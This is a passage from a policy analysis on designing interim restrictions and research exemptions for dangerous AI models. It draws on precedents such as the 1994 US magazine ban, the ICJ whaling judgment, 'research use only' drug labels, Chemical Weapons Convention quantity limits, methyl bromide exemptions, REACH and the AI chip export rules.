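The Anchorage change was too small to distinguish from chance. Koper and colleagues attribute the overall result largely to the existing stock, which kept growing after the ban. Importers could bring in foreign magazines if they certified that the magazines predated the ban, a claim American officials found hard to check. Importers brought in 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000 and had permission for 47 million. Magazines were also cheap. One for the TEC-9, a common assault pistol, cost about $16.50 when the gun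 cost $260, so anyone who could afford the gun could probably still afford the magazine after its price doubled.

The ten-year limit made the law harder to judge. Congress had ordered a first study within 30 months, and its data ended in mid-1996. The researchers inferred from rising prices that criminals were using fewer large magazines, but the 2004 evaluation found that they had been wrong. It also concluded that the ban's effects were still unfolding and might take several more years to appear in full. The ban expired three months later, on 13 September 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*).

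A longer ban might not have had a measurable effect either. Koper and colleagues suggest that the ban could have reduced the number of gunshot victims by at most about 5%, because few attackers fire more than ten shots. An effect that small is difficult to detect even without a large existing stock. The evaluation therefore shows that a ten-year ban that left tens of millions of magazines in circulation had no measurable effect on gun violence, not that limiting magazines is useless.

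### The EU's extra time for existing models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives them until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents.

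The grace period lasts two years and does not exempt older models permanently. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's dates for high-risk AI systems, but the proposal left the August 2027 date for these models unchanged. The Commission's guidelines also spare providers from retraining an old model where, for example, information about its training data is no longer available.

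Open models are four to seven months behind the leaders, so a model from July 2025 will be far from the frontier by August 2027, which makes the extra time less generous than it looks. The rule might have encouraged developers to release models early, much as the debate in Congress encouraged gun makers to produce more, but there is little sign that this happened on a large scale. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off.

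The Commission generally treats a model that its provider keeps developing as the same model, so an old model could arguably keep the later deadline even after major improvements. This matters little for paperwork requirements, but a similar provision in an access restriction would let a developer add dangerous capabilities to an exempt model. A drafter should end the exemption when the model's tested capabilities exceed a set level.

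The Act's approach also works better for duties than for restrictions on access. If a provider writes its documentation two years late, the public loses only some information in the meantime, but nobody could undo two more years of downloads of dangerous weights.

### Closing accounts and finding copies

A developer that hosts its model can start a restriction at once by closing accounts, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Advance notice would let users collect more answers first, possibly enough to distil some of the model's abilities into another model. Most of that risk comes from the volume of answers, so on the day of the announcement the developer could cap each account at its usual level of use, then let existing customers finish their work over the following days. If officials fear that a single answer could do serious harm, they should block that kind of request immediately and leave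 the rest of the service running.

The Huawei licence is a useful precedent because it let companies maintain what customers already had while stopping most new supply. However, it was renewed more than once, which an interim order should avoid. If a hospital needs 60 days to move its software to another model, the order should allow 60 days from the start and require the hospital to report on its progress halfway through.

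Weights are harder to restrict than guns or memory chips. The 1994 gun ban was supposed to work by making the old stock scarce and expensive, but weights do not wear out, copying them costs almost nothing, and one person with a copy can supply everyone else. If a government announces that it will restrict a model's weights in 30 days, it should expect people to make copies throughout the month, including people who had no interest in it before.

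A restriction on unreleased weights should therefore take effect before the public hears of it, through a private order to the developer. Once the weights are released, a restriction can still apply to cloud companies that run the model for large numbers of customers, but people who run it on their own machines can keep doing so.

### Drafting choices

The drafter has four main ways to limit what people gain from the period before a restriction starts.

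- **Set the freeze date before the announcement.** The order can let people keep or receive only what they held or had ordered on an earlier date, preferably before the first press reports. For HBM, the government could have capped December 2024 deliveries at each customer's monthly average for 2023. Regular customers would have received their usual supplies, and a rush would have gained them nothing. New customers would have no average to use, so they would need licences. The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for purchases that were lawful when they made them, so the earlier date should decide who qualifies for the exemption, not who has committed an offence.

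- **Require holders to register what they have.** Congress dropped a requirement to register later sales of the exempt guns while drafting the 1994 law, so nobody could track where they went. It treated machine guns differently, requiring registration from 1934 and closing the register to new guns for private owners in 1986. A register of weights is practical when a developer has given copies to a few dozen partners, because the developer already knows who they are. For public weights it should cover only companies that run the model for others. Officials would have to guard the list carefully, because it would also tell thieves where to look.

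- **Ban transfers.** Owners may keep what they have but may not sell it or pass it on, which stops the existing stock from supplying new users. Maryland did this in 1994 for magazines holding more than 20 rounds. Only about 2% of the guns that Baltimore police recovered had such magazines, so that case says little about how well a transfer ban works. For weights, a ban would be easiest to enforce against hosting sites and hard to enforce against individuals. It should let an organisation move its copy between its own machines, or the ban would stop routine backups.

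- **Keep windows for goods in transit short.** An exporter cannot easily turn back a ship that left port the day before a rule began. The November 2026 chip rule gives qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days, as Morrison Foerster explain, separately from the 90 days it gives data centres to get a licence. The exemption should depend on proof that the goods had left by the announcement, and the window should be no longer than the journey. The May 2020 rule allowed 120 days because it covered chips still in production, which take months to finish. Weights need no such window, since a download takes hours at most. For a hosted model, the closest equivalent is a long job already running when the order arrives, which might need a day or two to finish.

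## Defining research in an exemption

A person who has no stock when a restriction begins can still get access if the restriction exempts research. Research exemptions are common, but many don't say what counts as research or who decides. There are four main tests: the user's own word, which takes the least effort to apply; the purpose stated in an application; the kind of institution doing the work; and the design of the work itself, which is the hardest to fake. International whaling law let each government decide what counted as research, and no court examined the result for more than 26 years.

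### Whaling under research permits

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The moratorium was meant to be interim, and the commission was to assess its effects and consider other catch limits by 1990. The members never agreed on other limits, and the moratorium is still in force.

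Article VIII of the convention lets any member government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions that government thinks fit. Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the moratorium. The government must show its plans to the IWC's Scientific Committee in advance, but the committee can only comment on them. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable and allows them to sell the meat.

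Japan objected to the moratorium in time to be exempt from it, but withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia says Japan withdrew it under threat of American trade sanctions. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA. Its first plan proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year, but Japan dropped the sperm whales from the plan and began with 300 minke whales. Two more programmes followed.

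| Programme | Seasons | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987–88 to 2004–05 | 300 minke whales, later 400 | More than 6,700 minke whales |
| JARPA II | 2005–06 to 2013–14 | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales | About 3,600 minke whales by the court's count, 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, no humpbacks |
| NEWREP-A | 2015–16 to 2018–19 | 333 minke whales | 1,332 minke whales |

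Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling program JARPA II, which Australia called commercial whaling under the guise of research. Australia pointed to a study group appointed by the Japanese government, which in 1984 had recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) sets out both sides' arguments and the ruling.

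Japan had a serious defence. Supporters of the moratorium had justified it by saying there was too little data to manage whaling properly, so a country that wanted to lift it had good reason to collect data. Australia accepted that some of that data, such as stomach contents, can come only from dead whales. Japan's ships followed routes fixed in advance, including through areas with few whales, and took two animals at random from each group they met. Japan said a commercial fleet would instead mainly pick the larger animals of the most valuable species. Australia didn't claim that the planned catches would harm the whale populations.

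### The court's test

Australia asked the court to define scientific research by four features: clear and achievable objectives, appropriate methods that kill whales only if nothing else will work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court declined because it thought the list described good science rather than what the term meant in the treaty, and it offered no definition of its own.

The court first asked whether Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research. It found that the programme broadly did, because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The court then asked whether the whales were killed for purposes of that research, which it assessed by examining whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It didn't judge whether those objectives were important or whether Japan had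 chosen the best way to pursue them.

This test largely avoids motive. A programme can qualify even if officials also want to preserve jobs or a whaling fleet. But its research objectives must be enough on their own to justify its scale, so a government cannot kill extra whales to pay for the research. The court also expected the government that issued the permits to explain its reasons, and this requirement decided much of the case.

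**Other methods.** The court accepted that JARPA II needed to kill some whales, but it found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer. When a judge asked for such a study, Japan cited a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement about JARPA and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper favoured killing whales partly because doing so could recover the cost of the research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* describes non-lethal methods that Australia and others had meanwhile developed, such as satellite tagging, biopsies and acoustic tracking.

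**Scale.** Japan said it had doubled the minke target and added two species because JARPA II had new objectives, mainly monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species. The court found that the two programmes had much the same subjects and methods. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA, so it could not have used that review to work out how many whales it needed.

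**Sample sizes.** Japan calculated its minke sample size to detect changes over six years, but used twelve years for the other two species. In a simple model where researchers sample N whales a year for n years and fit a straight line to the yearly averages, the variance of the slope is proportional to 1/(N × n(n² − 1)). The term n(n² − 1) is 1,716 for twelve years and 210 for six, so detecting the same yearly change with the same precision in half the time takes about eight times as many whales a year, or four times as many in total. Japan's own calculations were more complicated, but they also required a larger yearly sample for a shorter period.

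The court did not find six years unreasonable in itself. But Japan gave inconsistent reasons for choosing it, and its own expert called the period arbitrary. Other choices in the plan, such as how small a change to look for, also repeatedly led to a sample of about 850 whales. The court thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had chosen that number first. Experts on both sides agreed that Japan had not clearly explained the choices in its plan.

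Japan met its target of 850 minke whales only in the first season. It caught 505 and 551 in the next two seasons, and 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed a ship fire and sabotage by activists. The court accepted that sabotage might explain part of the shortfall, but noted that the catch had fallen before the incidents Japan described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still give useful results if the research took longer, which made it hard to see why it needed 850. The programme's model of competition between species relied on data from all three species, yet Japan killed no humpbacks and its main ship could not haul large whales aboard.

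JARPA II had no end date. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Neither concerned the programme's stated objectives, and both used whales caught during an initial feasibility study.

On 31 March 2014, the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the permits. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plan to the Scientific Committee. A review of procedure alone would therefore not have stopped the programme.

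Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented, argued that the treaty leaves the decision primarily to the government issuing the permit. He thought the court should presume good faith, and that Australia should have had to prove the programme was unreasonable. He also thought that judges were not qualified to assess research design, and cited evidence that JARPA II's data had been useful to the Scientific Committee. He was right that the treaty does not address the burden of proof, which a drafter can easily specify. His point about expertise is weaker, because the programme's main defects were inconsistencies and missing explanations, which judges can assess without resolving disputes about whale biology.

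### What Japan did next

Japan said it would comply, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). It killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, but proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. An IWC expert panel reviewed the plan in 2015 and concluded that Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales to meet the programme's objectives. Japan started anyway that December. In October it had excluded disputes about marine living resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily sue again.

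The new programme covered only one species and had a smaller target, an end date and a fuller explanation. This was an improvement, and the judgment probably caused it. But the yearly catch of 333 was more than three times the 2012–13 catch. A test of design requires people to justify what they do, and a government with enough scientists can usually respond by writing a better plan.

The IWC rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling in September 2018, and in December Japan announced that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, and it ended its Antarctic research whaling. Japan no longer needed a research exemption outside the moratorium. Its decision to stop Antarctic whaling gives some support to Australia's view of the research, although a state outside the IWC would also have faced legal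 and diplomatic obstacles to hunting there.

### Products labelled for research only

A user's stated purpose matters most when the law depends on intention. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug partly by its intended use, such as treating a disease or affecting the body. A chemical sold for test-tube experiments may therefore not count as a drug, even if an identical one sold to patients does. Sellers use labels such as "for research use only" or "not for human consumption" to claim that their products fall outside the law.

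American regulators don't have to accept the label. The rule on intended use, 21 CFR 201.128, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infer a seller's intention from advertisements and the circumstances of the sale. In 2018 Congress added a similar safeguard to the Federal Analogue Act, which had encouraged the same labels on near copies of illegal drugs. Under the amendment, evidence that a substance wasn't labeled or marketed for human consumption isn't enough by itself to show that the seller didn't intend people to consume it.

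Genuine laboratory supply has its own exemption, 21 CFR 312.160. Unapproved drugs sold for laboratory tests must carry a prescribed warning label. The seller must also take care to ensure that the buyer regularly does such tests and will use the shipment for them, so it needs evidence about the buyer.

The recent trade involves injectable peptides (short chains of amino acids), including copies of the weight-loss and diabetes medicines known as GLP-1 drugs. In December 2024 the FDA wrote to four companies whose products carried research labels. The agency had found from their websites and social media pages that they were marketing the products for human use, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning letters against GLP 1 sellers*.

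The FDA sent many more letters in 2025 and 2026. In a letter of 17 June 2026, it rejected a research-only label because of evidence in the seller's product labelling. In a case reviewed that July, Pharma Now (2026) reported that a seller's claims about bone health, metabolism and protection of the nervous system had established the intended use. Kelley Drye's *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes*, a law-firm briefing, describes letters to five companies that had used research labels although their websites showed the products were for use as drugs. The FDA classed all these injectables as unapproved new drugs.

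This approach takes the regulator little work because the evidence is public. For one letter, the FDA reviewed a seller's website between January and March 2026. But the approach works only while sellers advertise health benefits. If a seller removes those claims, the FDA has to find out who is buying the product and why, which takes much longer.

It is also unclear how much the letters have reduced the trade. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs* that the FDA sent a batch of seven in 2026, after sending dozens for identical violations over the previous year. This suggests that earlier warnings did not deter other sellers. The FDA has also started to restrict imports of the ingredients through an import alert and a "green list" of accepted sources, National Law Review reports. These restrictions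 limit supply without requiring proof of what a particular seller intended.

### The EU AI Act's exemptions and testing limit

The EU's AI Act has two main research exemptions, but it does not define scientific research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The second mainly protects companies developing products, and it ends when the product reaches customers. Developers judge for themselves whether either exemption applies, and an authority may later disagree.

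Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out a recruitment tool on actual job applicants. Article 60 allows developers to run such tests on certain high-risk systems before release. The developer must submit a plan to the national market-surveillance authority, register the test, obtain informed consent from participants in most cases, and ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval.

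The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The developer can extend it once, for up to six more months, if it first notifies the authority and explains why. A company therefore cannot keep a product in public use indefinitely by calling it an experiment. The article's weak point is that it sets no waiting period before a developer may start a new test of a slightly changed system. A drafter who copies this limit should count tests of closely related systems together.

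Some critics worry that companies will present commercial work as research to qualify for the exemptions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, note that Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company might avoid the Act's duties without publishing anything useful to others, or classify work as research knowing that some of its data or models are likely to end up in products. Compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a financial reason to use the exemption this way. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so companies also have a reason to stay within the letter of the law.

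Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses and say there is little evidence of such behaviour so far. They cite whaling as a precedent, but the comparison is limited. Japan could kill and sell whales for as long as it kept issuing permits, whereas a company that sells an AI product loses the exemption for it. The company gains mainly time and whatever it learns from unregulated work. The greater risk is that data or models from the exempt project will reappear in a product when nobody can trace their origin any more.

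The second worry is that the exemptions are too narrow for honest researchers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that a researcher can lose the protection of both articles by publishing a model. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market, which can include offering it free of charge. Yet major AI conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models. The Act's separate open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and is only partial for general-purpose models. Researchers who lose the exemptions could face the same duties as a large company.

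This reading depends on the words "commercial activity". Under the Act, someone makes a model available on the market only if they supply it in the course of such activity. Under the European Commission's guide to product law, how regularly a supplier provides products and with what intentions both matter, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. A university group that posts one model with a paper therefore has a good argument that the duties do not apply to it, while a company laboratory that regularly releases models has a much weaker one.

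Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading because the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and also applies to public bodies. They concede that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority, but expect cautious legal departments to stop some researchers from publishing. They estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research, by analogy with the EU's data-protection law. The analogy is loose, but their concern about legal departments is plausible even if they are wrong about the law. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission accepted the need for guidance on both exemptions, mainly because of concerns about medical AI.

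Both worries arise because the exemptions depend on release. A company can stay exempt by keeping its work private, while a researcher who shares the same work may lose protection. This makes some sense for product safety, since a private model does less harm to the public, but it discourages people from letting others check their results. Ending the exemption when someone releases the weights is easier to justify in an interim restriction on a dangerous model, because preventing such a release is often the restriction's purpose. But the restriction should separately protect the publication of findings that don't reproduce the dangerous capability. The AI Act's exemptions do not make that distinction.

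### Choosing a definition

Different definitions call for different evidence, so the choice depends partly on what officials can obtain in the time they have.

| Test | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User's word | A label or signed declaration | A dishonest user can give it at no cost |
| Stated purpose | An application that names a research question | The work may not fit the question |
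| Institution | Proof of employment or registration | Excludes independent researchers and admits unrelated work |
| Ethics approval | A committee's approval of a named project | The committee may not understand the particular danger |
| Marketing and buyers | Advertisements, sales records and details of buyers | Officials often get it only after sales have begun |
| No release to others | Records of who has received the item | Favours secret work over published work |
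| Design and conduct | A plan, reasons for its scale, and records of what happened | Takes time and expert reviewers |

A research exemption should depend on the work being done, not on the institution doing it. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), an American appeals court held that a university's research could infringe a patent even if the university made no profit, because research is part of a university's business. The patent exemption covered only work done for amusement, curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry, which left out almost all modern science. Exempting everything a university does would be too broad, since universities also do contract work for companies and armed forces.

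Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 exempts scientific research that an appropriate ethics review body has approved. Researchers can show an approval letter, so officials don't have to judge the science themselves. But ethics committees mainly protect the people taking part in a study, so a committee might approve a project without considering whether its results would help an attacker.

Sometimes officials decide case by case, as they did with exceptions to the American pause on some pathogen research. That gives them discretion, but applicants still need to know what the officials are looking for. The whaling judgment supplies most of the questions. For an interim restriction on an AI model, an applicant could answer them in two pages:

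- **What is the research question?** "Testing the model's safety" is too vague for a reviewer to judge the plan against. "Whether the new filter blocks the reported bypass in other programming languages" would do.
- **Why does it need this model?** If an unrestricted model can answer the question, the applicant should use that one. This corresponds to Japan's failure to consider killing fewer whales.
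- **How much access does it need, and why?** The plan should explain how the number of requests follows from the question. A fixed cap, such as the quantity limits on some research chemicals, can supplement this explanation but not replace it.
- **When will it finish, and what will it report?** A project without an end date can outlast the reason for the exemption. Security findings may have to go first to the people who can fix the flaws, so reviewers shouldn't insist on immediate publication.

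Commercial funding should not disqualify an applicant, because companies do much of the useful security research. Under the court's rule on scale, the research alone must justify the amount of access, so an applicant cannot ask for more to serve paying customers. The applicant should also bear the burden of explaining the plan, which avoids the dispute that divided the judges in the whaling case.

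This test is easier to apply to a hosted model than to whaling. The developer has records of the requests, so a reviewer can compare the plan with actual use after two weeks. The court compared targets and catches more than eight years after JARPA II began. If a researcher asked for 5,000 requests to test a filter and made 50,000 on other subjects, the reviewer can ask why and suspend access. Researchers should be able to amend the plan if their results change the question, because good research often changes direction. If the researcher has a copy of the weights, the reviewer can't make this comparison, so the plan needs closer examination before access begins.

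Someone other than the applicant should make the decision, and preferably someone other than the developer, who may not welcome research that exposes faults in its model. A government testing body could do it, with a right of appeal to a second reviewer. The reviewing body would need to decide in much less than the 30 days allowed under Article 60, since the whole June order lasted 18 days. For a four-month restriction, a three-day limit on simple applications would be reasonable. Evaluators already testing the model should keep their access in the meantime and submit their plans within the first week.

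## Limiting an exemption by quantity, place and time

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a dishonest applicant. Limits on quantity, place and time keep the damage small when that happens, because they apply whatever the applicant intends. Suppose an exemption admits N holders, each may have a quantity q, and a share f of them misuse everything they get. The most that can leak is f × N × q. Vetting lowers f, but nobody can measure f in advance, whereas the drafter can choose q. The possible leak also grows as new holders arrive, so the exemption needs a limit on the total quantity given to all holders. The leak cannot exceed that limit even if every holder is dishonest.

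### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows small amounts of even the most dangerous chemicals for peaceful work. These chemicals are listed in Schedule 1 and include the nerve agents sarin and VX and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a member state may make, acquire or keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and only in types and quantities that the purpose justifies. A country may also hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

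Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility" that the government has approved. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres together, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules limit how much a cheat could make between inspections. The annex allows some work elsewhere, in smaller amounts:

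| Place | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | International oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national total of 1 tonne | Declaration and inspection |
| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg | Declaration and inspection |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Declaration and inspection |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | None |

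The government must describe a new small-scale facility to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 180 days before it opens. Every year it reports what each declared site made, used, stored and sent elsewhere, and forecasts the next year's production. Inspectors visit and install monitoring instruments. At the 10 kg facilities they check that the quantities are consistent with the declared need and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both must normally give 30 days' notice. A country sending up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes need only give notice by the time of the transfer.

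A limit per holder needs a national total as well, because small amounts add up. A hundred laboratories that each make just under 100 g a year together produce almost 10 kg, the most a declared and inspected facility may make, and none of them has to report to the OPCW. Ten thousand such laboratories would reach the one-tonne national total. A hundred independent universities are unlikely to pool their chemicals, but a government could run a hundred laboratories itself. It may not exceed a tonne in total, but international inspectors cannot add up the output of undeclared laboratories, so the national total depends on each government keeping its own count.

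Even 100 g is dangerous, since a few milligrams of the strongest nerve agents can kill. The limit prevents a laboratory from supplying an army, which was the treaty's main concern, but a laboratory could still supply a murderer. Drafters have to decide which harm a limit should prevent before they choose the number.

The known breaches have involved chemicals outside the declared system. Syria kept undeclared chemicals after it joined in 2013. Britain concluded that Russia had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Members then added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the OPCW (2020) advised them that the existing declaration rules would apply to the additions. The same limits could therefore cover new chemicals without renegotiating quantities.

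The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars members from holding types or quantities of germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no maximum quantity and provides no inspectors. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not send them.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention in 1972. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose institutes did both weapons work and medical research, and the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.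 In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. During the Cold War, a government that suspected the programme had no permitted quantity to compare Soviet stocks with and no right to visit the sites. It could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

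Fixed limits in the Biological Weapons Convention would have made it harder to pass off large production plants as civilian ones, though they might not have stopped a government willing to break the whole treaty, which could have hidden its factories from inspectors. A limit in grams suits germs badly, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. A limit on the size of fermentation equipment, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on reaction vessels, would suit them better. Members negotiated for years over an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

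### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and cargo, damages the ozone layer. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended its ordinary production and import in developed countries from 2005 and in developing countries from 2015. Governments may apply for "critical-use" exemptions for users who have no practical alternative.

Applicants must request an exemption every year, stating the use and the tonnage. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which relies on a committee of specialists, checks each request against agreed criteria, including whether a feasible alternative exists. It can recommend the full amount or a smaller one, or ask for more information. The annual meeting of member governments then decides, and the panel publishes the amounts. Applicants must report their stocks and should not increase their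 consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. A decision by the 2024 meeting, published by the Ozone Secretariat, adds that all members should strive to respect the panel's results.

TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts since the exemptions began:

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
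| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2023 | 54 | 53 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 (panel's interim recommendation) |

The number of requests fell from more than 140 for 2005 to one for 2025, which was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The approved total rose in only a few of those years, most noticeably in 2015, when the ban began to apply to developing countries. The panel received its last request in 2025 and none in 2026, according to TEAP (2026).

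This decline happened mainly because countries asked for less, not because reviewers cut their requests. Governments approved at least 80% of the requested amount every year from 2005 to 2018. Having to justify the same tonnage again every year probably encouraged farmers to change, but new fumigants and methods also became available, and there is no comparison group to separate the two effects.

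The figures also omit some use. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks, and TEAP thinks unreported stocks may be substantial, at around 1,000 tonnes. It warns that a smaller request does not prove that users have switched, because some may be using gas from before the ban. In 2026 the panel reported that recent surveys had found unapproved uses, and that publications from China described unexplained emissions of about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The upper end of that range is more than half of what governments approved for 2005.

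#### The quarantine exemption

A separate exemption covers treatment that kills pests in traded goods, either to keep out a dangerous species (quarantine) or to meet an importing country's general requirements just before export (pre-shipment). Countries must report this use, but the protocol doesn't limit it. Reported consumption was 7,968 tonnes in 2023 and about 8,000 in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use total for 2024. It had fallen by about 20% over the few years before this slight rise. Developed countries have used much less since 2021, and developing countries now use almost twice as much. The panel thinks some of the treatment has moved from the exporting country to the importing one.

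New Zealand, for example, cut its reported use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Stricter emission limits led it to capture the gas after fumigation, which raised costs and made other treatments more competitive. But it also arranged for India to fumigate some logs on arrival. The only American producer has said it will stop at the end of 2026. Both changes could reduce use further without a cap.

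There is a reasonable case for not capping the exemption, since an invasive insect can do enormous damage and the amount of gas needed depends on how much countries trade. The case is much weaker for pre-shipment treatment, where TEAP finds several alternatives that are safer and at least as effective. It suggests that governments consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. The concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has barely fallen, if at all, since 2019, and the panel doesn't expect a further decline unless emissions from quarantine use and unknown sources fall.

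The uncapped exemption has also covered work that belonged under the capped one. The United States is the only country that classes soil treatment for nursery crops as quarantine use, and it reported using up to 1,476 tonnes this way in 2009. Other countries treated the same kind of work as a controlled use and phased it out. Canada therefore applied each year for a few tonnes for one strawberry nursery, while American nurseries needed no critical-use approval. The panel believes the American use has since fallen but has no accurate figures.

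There is also a small exemption for emergencies. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* gives the limit as 20 tonnes. A government can use up to that amount after notifying the secretariat, and the panel reviews the use afterwards. Checking the reasons after the use is tolerable because the limit is low.

### Five years for chemical research

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires companies to register a substance and supply safety data once they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. Its research exemptions combine limits on quantity and time. It defines scientific research partly by volume, as work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne a year. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) explains that such work is also exempt from the regulation's restrictions and from its authorisation requirement for especially hazardous substances. Because of the volume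 limit, a company can't exempt large-scale production by calling it research.

Larger amounts come under an exemption for product and process research, such as testing a new substance in a pilot plant. Article 9, as reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Exemption from the general obligation to register*, exempts a company from registration for five years. The company may work alone or with customers it has listed, and may make only as much as the research requires. It must notify the agency and can normally start two weeks later. The agency can impose conditions, for example that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, that it never reaches the public, and that the company collects any leftover substance for disposal when the exemption ends.

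The agency can extend the exemption for up to five more years, or up to ten for substances used only to develop medicines or never placed on the market. The company must show that its research programme justifies the extra time, and ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022) sets out a procedure for deciding whether it does ("PPORD" is the agency's abbreviation for this kind of research). When the first five-year periods ran out, the agency had to explain to companies how to request an extension, according to ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017).

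The arrangement makes it easy to start and harder to continue, which suits research because the applicant knows much more after a few years than at the start. One weakness is that it sets no fixed limit above one tonne, so the agency depends on the company's estimate of what it needs. Japan's whaling sample sizes failed because of the same problem. Fifteen years is also a very long time to count as development, though a new medicine can take that long.

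### The small-order exception for AI chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted small orders whatever their purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), each buyer could receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26,900,000 in a calendar year, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. Buyers based in China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, or with a parent company there, did not qualify. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that most chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

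BIS wrote parts of the limit carefully. The limit applied to a buyer's total from all sellers, so a buyer could not get more by ordering from several. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, which are harder to track.

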